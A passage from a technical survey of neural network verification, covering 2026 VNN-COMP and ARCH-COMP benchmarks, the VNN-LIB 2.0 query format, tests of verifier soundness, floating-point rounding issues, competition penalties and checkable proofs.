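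The box contains many images that the camera could not record. Suppose the edge of a bright object moves across two pixels, so that one has brightness t and the other 1 − t, with t between 0 and 1. Their sum is always 1, but each pixel alone ranges from 0 to 1, so the box also includes images in which both are dark or both are bright. A proof for the box therefore covers every camera position, but a counterexample may be an image that no position would produce.

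The movements are also tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. But because the camera moves along a single line, a user could cover a centimetre with 500 such intervals placed end to end. Covering a comparable range of independent pixel changes this way would be infeasible.

Another approach is to include in the network the step that produces the image. In the two-pixel example, a new first layer would compute t and 1 − t, and the query would give a range only for t. A verifier that tracks how both pixels depend on t then finds that their sum is exactly 1.

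The Marabou team's dist_shift benchmark does this for handwritten digits that lean to one side. A generative network g takes a digit x and a short list of numbers v that describes the shear, and produces the sheared digit. A classifier f then labels it. The property is

f(g(x, v)) = the correct digit, for every v with |vⱼ − μⱼ| ≤ r

where μ is a typical shear for that digit, computed by another network. The query fixes all 784 pixels of x by giving each the same lower and upper limit. The combined network has 792 inputs, which leaves eight for v. Six tools settled all 72 instances, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples.

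These proofs cover only the images that g can produce, so their practical value depends on how closely g imitates real slanted handwriting. An advantage over MetaRoom is that every counterexample corresponds to an image from g, which a person can look at and judge.

### Reworded sentences

safeNLP uses two collections of sentences. One contains questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which European law requires chatbots to answer truthfully. The other contains medical queries, where a chatbot's advice could cause harm. Each collection has a "positive" and a "negative" class, and its proposers, Marco Casadio and colleagues, built the specifications as follows:

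1. Take a positive sentence and generate variants with the same meaning, by changing characters and words and by having the language model Vicuna rephrase the whole sentence.
2. Convert each variant into an embedding of 30 numbers, using Sentence-BERT, a network designed to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings.
3. For each of the 30 positions, record the lowest value lⱼ and the highest value uⱼ among the variants.

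The classifier has 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, and a score for each class. The query asks for a point that satisfies

lⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every j, and negative score ≥ positive score

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances within the limit of 20 seconds each. They proved 418 boxes and found a counterexample in the other 662. The low share of proofs, 39%, is therefore not due to weak verifiers. The proposers had even trained the classifiers adversarially on boxes of this kind.

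A classifier can violate the property on a box without misclassifying any sentence. Suppose embeddings had two numbers and three variants of a positive sentence were at (0, 0), (0.5, 0.6) and (1, 1). A classifier that answers "positive" whenever the first number minus the second is below 0.5 gets all three right. But the smallest box around them is the unit square, which contains (1, 0), where the classifier answers "negative". A verifier would correctly return "sat", even if no English sentence had an embedding near (1, 0). A 30-dimensional box has more than a billion corners, and the variants are only scattered points inside it.

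Conversely, a proved box can leave out sentences that matter. If a new rewording and the n existing variants are independent draws from the same source, the new one falls outside the box in any given dimension with probability 2/(n + 1). With 100 variants, that is about 2% per dimension, but the probability of falling outside in at least one of the 30 dimensions could be as high as 59%. Real users may also phrase things in ways that the generation methods never would, which makes a miss more likely.

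The specification also covers only positive sentences, so a classifier that always answered "positive" would pass all 1,080 checks but be useless as a filter. A user therefore needs the classifier's accuracy on both classes as well as the number of proofs.

Better-shaped sets would remove some of these problems. In the two-number example, requiring the two numbers to differ by at most 0.2 would keep all three variants and exclude (1, 0). This condition links two inputs, so a plain box can't express it.

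### Rules for predictions and controllers

The following four benchmarks check whether a network's output obeys an engineering rule, rather than whether its label stays the same, although some of the Collins instances still check robustness. The counts are α,β-CROWN's results in 2026.

| Benchmark | Network | Proved | Violated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL CNN | Predicts how long an aircraft part will last | 45 | 17 | 0 |
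| ml4acopf | Predicts how to run a power grid | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Controls a quadrotor | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| cersyve | Certifies that a control system stays safe | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Collins Aerospace's networks read 400 to 800 sensor measurements taken over time and predict a part's remaining useful life, f(x). Some of the properties are robustness properties in which 2 to 16 measurements change by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity properties require the prediction to move in the right direction. If a reading xⱼ rises with wear, for example, a higher reading shouldn't lengthen the predicted life:

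f(x′) ≤ f(x) whenever xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ 1.2xⱼ and the other readings stay the same

Since x is a fixed recording, f(x) is a known number, and checking this property is an ordinary query with one network. The property is weaker than full monotonicity because it compares each x′ only with x. A prediction that fell from 100 hours to 60 and then rose to 90 as wear increased would pass.

If-then properties use wider ranges chosen by an engineer:

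if aⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ bⱼ for every j, then L ≤ f(x) ≤ U

Seven tools settled all 62 instances, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between the leading verifiers. The published totals don't break down the 17 violations by kind of property.

The power-grid networks take the electricity demand at each point of a grid and predict a way to meet it. The prediction has to respect limits on generators, voltages and lines, and power has to balance at every node i:

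|generationᵢ − demandᵢ − total flow out along the linesᵢ| ≤ τ

where τ is a small tolerance. The calculation built into the network outputs the violation, and the query asks whether it can exceed τ when demand varies around a reference case. They had adjusted the ranges and tolerances until a simple PGD attack found no violations, yet α,β-CROWN still found six. They also caution that their variations in demand don't exactly match physical laws, so even a proof covers a somewhat artificial set of conditions.

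Stability concerns what happens when a controller acts repeatedly. A Lyapunov function V is a kind of distance from the target state, zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If V falls at every step, the system keeps moving towards the target. For a system that moves in steps, the usual condition is

V(x⁺) < V(x) for every state x with c₁ < V(x) < c₂

where x⁺ is the state after the controller has acted once. Suppose the state is a single position x, the controller moves it by −0.5x, and V(x) = |x|. Then x⁺ = 0.5x, so V halves at every step and the condition holds. A controller that moved it by −2.5x would overshoot to −1.5x, and V would grow. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a ReLU network can compute V, and the whole condition fits into one network.

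In LSNC-ReLU, the state has six numbers, and each instance covers a randomly chosen ring of states between two values of V. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 80 instances, although the network has just 275 parameters. NNV and PyRAT found a few counterexamples. The instances are probably hard because V(x⁺) and V(x) can be nearly equal, so even slightly loose bounds fail to show that V decreases. The proposers replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network to avoid sines and cosines. The proofs therefore apply only to this approximation, and any error in it needs separate treatment.

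The cersyve benchmark covers every state that a system might enter, within the limits set on the state space, unlike proofs for separate images, which leave gaps between the regions they check. A certificate network h marks a state x as safe when h(x) ≤ 0. For every such state, the verifier must prove that x is within the safety limits and that the next state x⁺ also satisfies h(x⁺) ≤ 0, so the system can never leave the safe region.

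### Fairness and errors in the weights

Tumlin and colleagues use NNV to check whether a network treats people equally when a sensitive attribute a, such as sex, changes. Counterfactual fairness in their sense requires the same prediction when only a changes. Individual fairness also lets the other features vary a little:

f(x′, a′) = f(x, a) for every a′ and every x′ with |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε

This is local robustness with one feature free to take any permitted value. They tested two small networks trained on Adult Census, a standard set of records about people's jobs and incomes:

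| Network | Measure | Only a changes | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons | Certified fair | 89% | 87% | 69% | 22% |
| | Time per person | 0.8 s | 0.9 s | 2.2 s | 5.5 s |
| One hidden layer of 50 neurons | Certified fair | 87% | 86% | 71% | 27% |
| | Time per person | 0.7 s | 2.6 s | 21.8 s | 98.7 s |

When only a two-valued attribute changes, running the network once with each value gives the answer, so a verifier is useful only when other features vary too. But when they can vary by ε = 0.10, a failure may have little to do with the sensitive attribute, because two people of the same sex whose other features differ by that much might also get different predictions. The score doesn't separate these cases. Neither definition detects a network that discriminates through a related feature, such as occupation, because the check holds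 that feature nearly fixed.

NNV can also keep the input fixed and let the weights vary. Engineers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, and hardware faults can change them too. The property becomes

the label stays the same for every W′ with |W′ᵢⱼ − Wᵢⱼ| ≤ δ

If the input to the two-neuron network is (0.5, 0.5) and each of the four hidden weights can be wrong by up to 0.1, then z₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, z₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the score of B is at most 1.2. The answer therefore stays A if c = 1.5. With a fixed input, the layer's output is a linear function of its weights, so ModelStar, NNV's method for weight errors, represents that output exactly.

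Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar on a network with five hidden layers that classifies MNIST digits. They let every weight in one layer vary by 0.2% of the range of that layer's weights, about the rounding error from storing weights with 8 bits. ModelStar proved that the label would not change for 69 of 100 images, and an earlier method, Certificated-Robust, proved this for 13. Each method left its remaining images undecided, so the difference reflects the methods' precision on the same network.

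Storing a whole network at 8-bit precision changes every layer, but the 69 proofs cover errors in only one layer. Allowing errors in several layers makes ModelStar's sets much larger and slower to analyse. ModelStar also doesn't yet model the low-precision arithmetic that such a network would use.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Several of these benchmarks needed an altered network because the first version of VNN-LIB assumed one network with one input list and one output list. In LinearizeNN, the permitted output depends on the input, so its proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output. Roy and colleagues object to such workarounds because the verified file then differs from the deployed one. The first version also had no formal grammar, and different tools accepted slightly different queries.

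*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a version that addresses these problems, along with ready-made software for reading queries. A query can now involve several networks, several inputs and outputs per network, and values from hidden layers.

Monotonicity of the two-neuron network illustrates the difference. The score of B should never fall when x₁ rises and x₂ stays the same. In the old format, someone first has to build a merged network with inputs X0 and X2 for the two values of x₁ and X1 for the shared x₂. Its outputs Y0 and Y1 are the two scores of B, and Y2 is X2 − X0. The query is then

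```
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X2) (<= X2 1.0)))
(assert (<= 0.0 Y2))
(assert (> Y0 Y1))
```

Version 2.0 needs no merged network. After an opening line that gives the version, the query declares the original network twice:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(declare-network g
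  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [2]))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X[0]) (<= X[0] U[0]) (<= U[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X[1]) (<= X[1] 1.0) (== X[1] U[1])))
(assert (> Y[1] V[1]))
```

Y[1] and V[1] are the scores of class B. Both queries are "unsat" because that score is the largest of 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁, and none of these decreases when x₁ increases. The line `(equal-to f)` specifies that both declarations refer to the same network, so the verifier can reuse bounds from one copy for the other.

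The type `real` permits a tool to treat the network as computing with exact real numbers, while `float32` refers to the deployed network's rounded arithmetic. The old format did not distinguish the two, so a user couldn't specify which arithmetic a proof should cover.

The new grammar includes multiplication, which allows nonlinear conditions such as x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. Ladner and colleagues present support for arithmetic as an advance, but Roy and colleagues say the old version had the same operations. The old version had no formal grammar, so tools could easily differ on what it allowed. Version 2.0 still has no sine or cosine, so the power-grid benchmark would need its built-in calculation in either format.

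Every regular benchmark in 2026 came in both formats. Four extended-track benchmarks came only in the new format, and two of them use the ACAS Xu networks again. The organisers have not yet published descriptions of these two, so only their names and results are known.

The isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmark compares networks that have the same structure but different weights, as happens after retraining or rounding. A typical requirement would be that their outputs never differ by more than δ:

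|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for every permitted x

Analysing the two networks together can give a tighter bound on the difference between their outputs. If every hidden weight of the two-neuron network grows by 10%, the score of B also grows by 10%, so the two versions' scores differ by at most 0.2. A tool that computed the two ranges separately, [0, 2] and [0, 2.2], could prove only that the scores differ by at most 2.2. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances, proving 46 and finding counterexamples for the other four. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes that track relations between networks, proved 40, and Vibecheck proved 34.

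All 50 instances of the monotonic ACAS Xu benchmark are violated. Four tools found all 50 counterexamples, and CORA found 47. Either the networks have a widespread fault or the property, like property 2 of the original ACAS Xu set, requires behavior that a network can work well without. Because no instance holds, the benchmark measures only how well tools find counterexamples.

Tools gave conflicting answers on at least one of the 50 instances in the benchmark with nonlinear conditions, which concerns adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, which accounts for every instance, but Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples.

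### Networks inside control loops

VNN-COMP benchmarks mostly concern a single run of a network. ARCH-COMP, a separate yearly event, includes a category for networks that control a moving system, where the network's output changes the system's state and the new state becomes the network's next input. In the 2026 edition, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The organisers publish results but don't rank the tools.

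One benchmark concerns a car that follows another at a speed v of about 30. The car in front brakes suddenly, and for the next five seconds the distance between them must satisfy

distance ≥ 10 + 1.4v

The network sets a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds, so a proof has to cover about 50 outputs and the motion between them, for every starting position and speed in a small range. All four tools proved the property in less than four seconds each.

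When a neural network controls a system, errors can build up at every step, as in recurrent networks. In the spacecraft-docking benchmark, the craft's speed limit rises with its distance from the target. The craft appears to stay within the limit in simulations, but no tool has proved that it does so for the full set of starting states. The set of possible states that CORA computed grew too large over the 40 seconds, and JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of starting velocities. The controllers in these benchmarks have fewer than a thousand neurons each, so network size isn't the main obstacle.

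Training for easy verification helps here as it does for image classifiers. In a benchmark where a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, tools checked one controller with ordinary training and another that engineers had trained on sets of states:

| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | No proof | 7.6 s |

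How a tool models the control loop can also change the result. immrax assumes that the network adjusts its output continuously, while the other three tools assume that each output stays fixed until the next control step. For a swinging pendulum, immrax found a violation of a property that the other three proved. Both results may be correct, since they apply to different systems, but only the one whose model matches the real controller is useful.

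### Whether robustness is losing its place

Robustness is still the largest category in VNN-COMP, with half the regular benchmarks and most of the instances. Several of the other properties are closely related to it. The MetaRoom, dist_shift and safeNLP benchmarks, like individual fairness, still require the label to stay the same and change only the set of inputs. As the field expands to new properties, it continues to use the same bounding and splitting methods.

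The competition also gives entrants more reason to work on robustness, since nearly all the regular-track instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved concern image classifiers. The four benchmarks that exist only in the new format count only in the extended track, and in two of them the network violates the property in every instance.

Stability, monotonicity and agreement between two networks differ more from robustness, and VNN-LIB 2.0 makes monotonicity and agreement much easier to state. Whether work on these properties grows faster will probably depend on engineers who can write realistic rules for their own systems. Robustness will probably remain the easiest source of test problems, but those problems may not reflect what users need proved.

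## When a verifier gives a wrong answer

On the 2026 cruise-control benchmark, α,β-CROWN returned "unsat" for at least one instance where Vibecheck returned "sat", but the organisers penalised neither tool. A verifier can go wrong in three ways. A bug can make its code depart from the sound method it implements. A proof that is correct for real numbers can fail for the deployed network because of rounding. And a tool can report a violation but supply an input that lies outside the permitted set or doesn't violate the property.

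Bugs and rounding can both cause a false proof, an "unsat" answer for a property that is false. This is the most harmful error for a user and the hardest to notice. An invalid counterexample does less damage because it is easy to detect.

### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

To catch a false proof, a tester needs a property that is false and a counterexample that the verifier's attacks won't find. If an attack does find it, the tool answers "sat" before it reaches the code that might contain the bug. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, explain how they made such properties for SoundnessBench:

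1. Generate random inputs with random labels. For ten of them, pick a point in the surrounding ball and a wrong label for it. Every feature of that point differs from the original input by at least 98% of the radius, so the point lies close to a corner of the ball.
2. Train the network to give the planted point its wrong label by a small margin. The penalty stops once the wrong class leads by 0.01. An ordinary cross-entropy loss would keep widening the lead, which makes the point easier for attacks to find.
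3. At the same time, train the network adversarially so that attacks on the ball fail. Training against new attacks tends to undo the protection against old ones, so each round reuses the attacks from the last 300 rounds.
4. Attack the finished network with AutoAttack and with 5,000 PGD steps from each of 1,000 starts. Keep only the planted points that these attacks miss.

Of the 260 points planted in 26 networks, 206 remained. Each network also has ten inputs without a planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that "unsat" is always wrong.

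The tests exposed false proofs by three well-known verifiers. Two of the average-pooling networks, which replace neighbouring values by their mean, had ten hidden counterexamples between them. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both returned "unsat" for all ten when they split neurons. When they split inputs, α,β-CROWN did so for seven and NeuralSAT for four. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for all ten hidden counterexamples in a tanh network and for 19 of 20 in two small vision transformers. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, though neither could process the transformers.

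α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute their bounds with auto_LiRPA, so Zhou and colleagues think it likely that they shared one bug. Agreement between these tools is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between tools with separate code. SuperSimple uses the same library.

A clean record on SoundnessBench is also weaker evidence that a tool is sound if the tool usually runs out of time, because it then has few chances to give a false proof. On one convolutional network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved all the ordinary inputs robust, while Marabou proved one in ten.

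The 2026 competition used a newer version, with 60 instances on a plain feed-forward network and a residual one:

| Tool | "Unsat" | "Sat" | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

SuperSimple's PGD attack found no counterexamples, so a basic attack does miss the planted points. The best tools can now find them. α,β-CROWN found 45, possibly because it can also attack the smaller subproblems it creates during its search. However, its team proposed the benchmark, so it had more opportunity than others to prepare.

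### Networks that are robust by construction

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built the opposite kind of test in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. The network is robust by design in all 225 problems, so "sat" is always a wrong answer.

One of their designs subtracts two neurons that share an input s but have different constants:

ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s − 0.1)

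The difference ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s − 0.1) is never negative, because s + 0.1 is always larger than s − 0.1 and ReLU never decreases. If the correct class scores 0.5 plus this difference and every other class scores 0, the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere. But when s ranges over [−1, 1], interval bounds only place the difference between −0.9 and 1.1, so the lowest margin they can guarantee is −0.4. The designers can add more pairs of ReLUs like this to make the proof harder without changing the right answer.

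Another test design starts with an ordinary small network. An exact solver finds the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the verifier then checks robustness within a slightly smaller radius, in some cases 99.99% of that distance.

Each of the five verifiers had ten minutes per problem:

| Verifier | Proved | False "sat" | Timed out or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
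| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false violations to numerical tolerances. If the nearest adversarial example is 0.05 away, a ball with a radius of 99.9% of that distance stops 0.00005 short of it. A tool that lets inputs exceed the radius by 0.0001 will accept the example as a violation even though it lies outside the ball.

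Not all 225 answers are equally certain. For 22 problems with polynomial networks, the evidence of robustness is that a numerical search from 50 random starts found no point where the margin reaches zero. Such a search can miss a point, as an attack can. The 31 problems based on exact distances depend on an optimiser, which normally has small tolerances.

These problems are all robust, so none of them can expose a false proof. Troxell and colleagues found a false proof separately by raising the radius above the exact distance. The verifier, which they leave unnamed, checked the rival classes one at a time with a mixed-integer solver but returned only the result for the last class. For a ten-digit classifier, suppose an adversarial example could turn a "0" into a "3" but not into a "9". The tool would wrongly return "unsat" if "9" were last in the list, but "sat" if "3" were last. The developers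 have since fixed the bug.

### Comparing bounds with actual runs

Some verifier bugs can be detected without knowing the right answer. If a verifier calculates that a neuron's value stays within a certain range for all permitted inputs, but running the network on one of those inputs gives a value outside it, the calculated range is wrong. Ladner and colleagues say that ACT checks its own bounds this way, citing a 2026 paper on the method by Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui.

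Suppose a bug gave the two-neuron network an upper bound of 1.5 on the score of B. Running the network at (1, 0) gives 2, which proves the bound is wrong. A smaller error is harder to catch. If the faulty bound were 1.99, the score would exceed it on only about 0.25% of the square, and 100 random inputs would all miss that region about 78% of the time. Checking the hidden neurons as well gives more chances to notice a fault and helps to locate it. But the check covers only the bounds, so it would not have caught the bug that ignored all but the last rival class, because every bound there could have been correct.

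### When rounding changes the answer

Networks usually store numbers in 32-bit floating-point form, which keeps about seven significant digits. Just above 16,777,216, this format can represent only even whole numbers, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Suppose class A scores 0.5 and the score of class B is the sum of 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. The predicted class then depends on the order of addition:

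| Calculation | Score of B | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 | 0 | A |
| (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 | 1 | B |
| Exact arithmetic | 1 | B |

A verifier that reasons about real numbers can correctly prove that the network outputs B, even though a device that adds from left to right will still output A.

PyRAT's outward rounding on a CPU protects against the verifier's own rounding errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the computed range includes the device's output. If a verifier cancels the two large terms before adding 1, its range contains only the exact answer, 1, and excludes the 0 that the device computes.

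*No Soundness in the Real World* makes the general argument that bounds on a network's exact output don't necessarily contain the output a device produces. Its experiments used networks designed to detect features of the device, such as the order and precision of its calculations, and change their answer accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested. Troxell and colleagues also cite an earlier attack of this type. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and colleagues used rounding errors to hide a backdoor from a verifier.

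Such networks are traps, and ordinary ones seldom add and subtract numbers this large. For a sum of n terms in any order, the 32-bit rounding error is at most about

(n − 1) × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × (the sum of the terms' absolute values)

When a neuron sums 1,000 terms no larger than 1, the rounding error is at most about 0.06 and usually far smaller. A verifier could widen each neuron's range by this limit to cover every possible order of addition. But the wider ranges would feed into later layers and loosen the final bound, so the verifier could no longer prove some true properties.

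Rounding therefore matters to a user who trained the network mainly when a property holds or fails by a very small margin. Someone who downloads a network from an untrusted source has more reason to worry, because its designer could have introduced a rounding problem deliberately. The `float32` type in VNN-LIB 2.0 lets such a user specify properties in rounded arithmetic, but the order of addition can still differ between devices.

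### What counts as a counterexample

Rounding also affects how the competition's organisers judge "sat" answers. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem, because a property can be true as written but false with the tolerance applied. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2025, according to Troxell and colleagues, the organisers settled disagreements over tolerances by majority vote. Voting is a poor way to determine which answer is correct, especially when several tools share the same library.

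Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted set. The organisers run the network on that input in a fixed software environment and check the outputs, ignoring any output values that the tool supplied. If the output misses the violation condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers can't use that counterexample to penalise another tool for answering "unsat".

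The two-neuron network illustrates the possible rulings. With c = 2.00005 it is robust, since the score of B never exceeds 2.

| c | Submitted input | Margin | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | (1, 0) | −0.5 | Correct, and shows that any "unsat" is wrong |
| 2.00005 | (1, 0) | 0.00005 | Accepted, but doesn't count against an "unsat" |
| 2.00005 | (1.0001, 0) | −0.00015 | Incorrect, because the input is outside the square |

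This probably explains the cruise-control result. α,β-CROWN would have lost 150 points if Vibecheck or PyRAT had produced an exact counterexample, so the disputed counterexample was presumably valid only within the tolerance. Contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, although a borderline counterexample no longer takes precedence over a proof.

The organisers acknowledge that their reference run is also subject to rounding error. If a network's true margin is slightly above zero, the reference run may compute a margin slightly below zero, and a verifier with a correct proof about real numbers would then lose points.

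A tool could also break the strict rule for inputs through ordinary rounding. In 32-bit floating point, 0.1 becomes roughly 0.1000000015, so a tool that sets a feature to its upper limit of 0.1 may submit a value just outside the permitted range.

### The 2026 penalties

The organisers' error table combines wrong answers with missing counterexamples. An invalid counterexample is the only possible error on a property that holds. On a property that is false, the error could be a false proof or a counterexample that was missing or invalid. Comparing each tool's totals with those of the tools that solved the most instances narrows down some cases:

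| Tool | Penalties | Benchmarks | What the totals suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks | Invalid counterexamples, by its developer's account |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 | At least 65 on false properties, type of error unclear |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, MalBeWare 2, ACAS Xu 1, cersyve 1 | Mostly unclear |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | Unclear |
| ACT | 10 | Sheared digits 7, ACAS Xu 3 | At least 2 invalid counterexamples |
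| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation | Probably false proofs |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | On a false property, type of error unclear |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | Unclear |

ACT received three penalties on ACAS Xu. It correctly proved 132 of the 139 properties that hold and found counterexamples for 46 of the 47 that are false, so at most one penalty can concern a false property. At least two must therefore concern properties that hold, where the only possible error is an invalid counterexample.

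On safeNLP, NeuralSAT gave correct answers for all but 28 of the 418 properties that hold and all but 89 of the 662 that are false, so at least 58 of its 86 penalties must concern false properties. The totals don't show whether it returned "unsat" or failed to supply a valid input in those cases. The same is unclear for most of nnenum's penalties and for α,β-CROWN's single one. The organisers have released each tool's raw results, which should show what it answered in each case.

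The totals give an upper bound on the false proofs that the competition detected. If every penalty were for a false proof, false proofs would make up 5.4% of NeuralSAT's "unsat" answers, 7.8% of nnenum's and 0.05% of α,β-CROWN's. The true shares of detected false proofs may be much lower, but these bounds don't include any false proofs that the competition missed.

SobolBox's two penalties probably come from missed violations, because both were on false properties and its method infers "unsat" from sampled outputs. SuperSimple's 14 penalties are more surprising, because its bounding method is sound. On SAT ReLU, a violating input only just meets both output conditions, since one output must reach 1 and can't exceed it, while the other must fall to 0 and can't go lower. A tiny rounding error could make such a violation disappear.

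### ACT's 200 answers on the vision transformers

ACT's 200 "unsat" answers, against α,β-CROWN's 123, drew no penalty, but there is a worrying precedent. In 2023 Marabou also reported 100% of its instances on the same benchmark as proved, and Zhou and colleagues report that this result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. On the sheared digits, ACT correctly answered "unsat" for all 64 properties that hold, but it found a valid counterexample for only one of the eight that are false and received penalties on the other seven. If those seven answers were also "unsat", ACT may give that answer too readily on networks with curved functions. If they were "sat" answers with faulty inputs, they have little bearing on the transformers.

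Many of ACT's 200 answers may still be true. The benchmark's designers had removed the images with known adversarial examples, so a program that always printed "unsat" without analysing the network might be right most of the time, and its false proofs would rarely be detected. The published evidence neither confirms nor refutes ACT's result.

The original SoundnessBench provides a direct test. It has two small vision transformers with 20 hidden counterexamples, and a sound tool must not answer "unsat" on any of them. The 2026 version has no transformers, and ACT didn't enter it.

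### Proofs that another program can check

Users would have to trust a verifier less if each "unsat" came with a proof that a separate, simpler program could check. For the two-neuron network with c = 2.5, a violation requires B ≥ 2.5, and the proof can consist of three cases:

| Case | Facts to combine | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | B = ReLU(z₂), ReLU(z₂) ≤ z₂/2 + 1, z₂ ≤ 2 | B ≤ 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | B = x₁ + x₂, x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 | B ≤ 2 |
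| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | B = 2x₁, x₁ ≤ 1 | B ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the three cases cover every input, that each listed fact is true, and that combining the facts gives the stated limit. It doesn't need a record of how the verifier chose the cases. It can also use exact fractions, which removes the verifier's rounding errors from the argument.

The same idea works in larger networks. When a case contains only linear inequalities and no input satisfies them all, Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear systems, guarantees a short proof. The verifier supplies a non-negative multiplier for each inequality, and adding the multiplied inequalities produces a contradiction, such as 2.5 ≤ 2. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Omri Isac and colleagues added proofs based on this lemma to Marabou. On the ACAS Xu networks, Marabou produced proofs in almost all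 cases with little extra work. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (NeurIPS 2025), by NeuralSAT's developers, also addresses the problem.

Long searches create large proofs. In the clipping experiments described earlier, α,β-CROWN visited about 1.5 million cases on ACAS Xu even with its tightest bounds. Roughly half of these would be final cases that each need a proof. Storing one 8-byte number for each of the 300 neurons in every final case would take about 1.8 gigabytes, and a full proof would also have to justify the hidden neurons' ranges. A checker could recompute the bounds instead, but it would take longer and need more of the complicated code it is supposed to check.

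A complete proof would have exposed the bug that returned only the last rival class's result, because the arguments for the other classes would have been missing or invalid. The proof wouldn't solve the rounding problem in the deployed network unless the checker modelled that network's arithmetic. The checker must also read the network and the property correctly, or it could confirm a valid proof of the wrong statement.

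Another remedy is to prove the verifier's own code correct. Engineers state in a formal language that the program must return "unsat" only when the property holds, then use a proof assistant or similar tool to show that the code does so. Individual runs then don't need their own proofs. Interval bound propagation is a natural candidate because each layer takes only a few lines of arithmetic. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN is much harder to prove correct. It combines several search methods with PyTorch and graphics-card code, all of which the proof would have to cover or assume correct. Its developers also change it every year, and each change could require new proofs.

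With a separate checker, developers can change the search as long as the final proof keeps the same format. Ladner and colleagues list requiring a proof with every "unsat" answer as a long-term goal for the competition.
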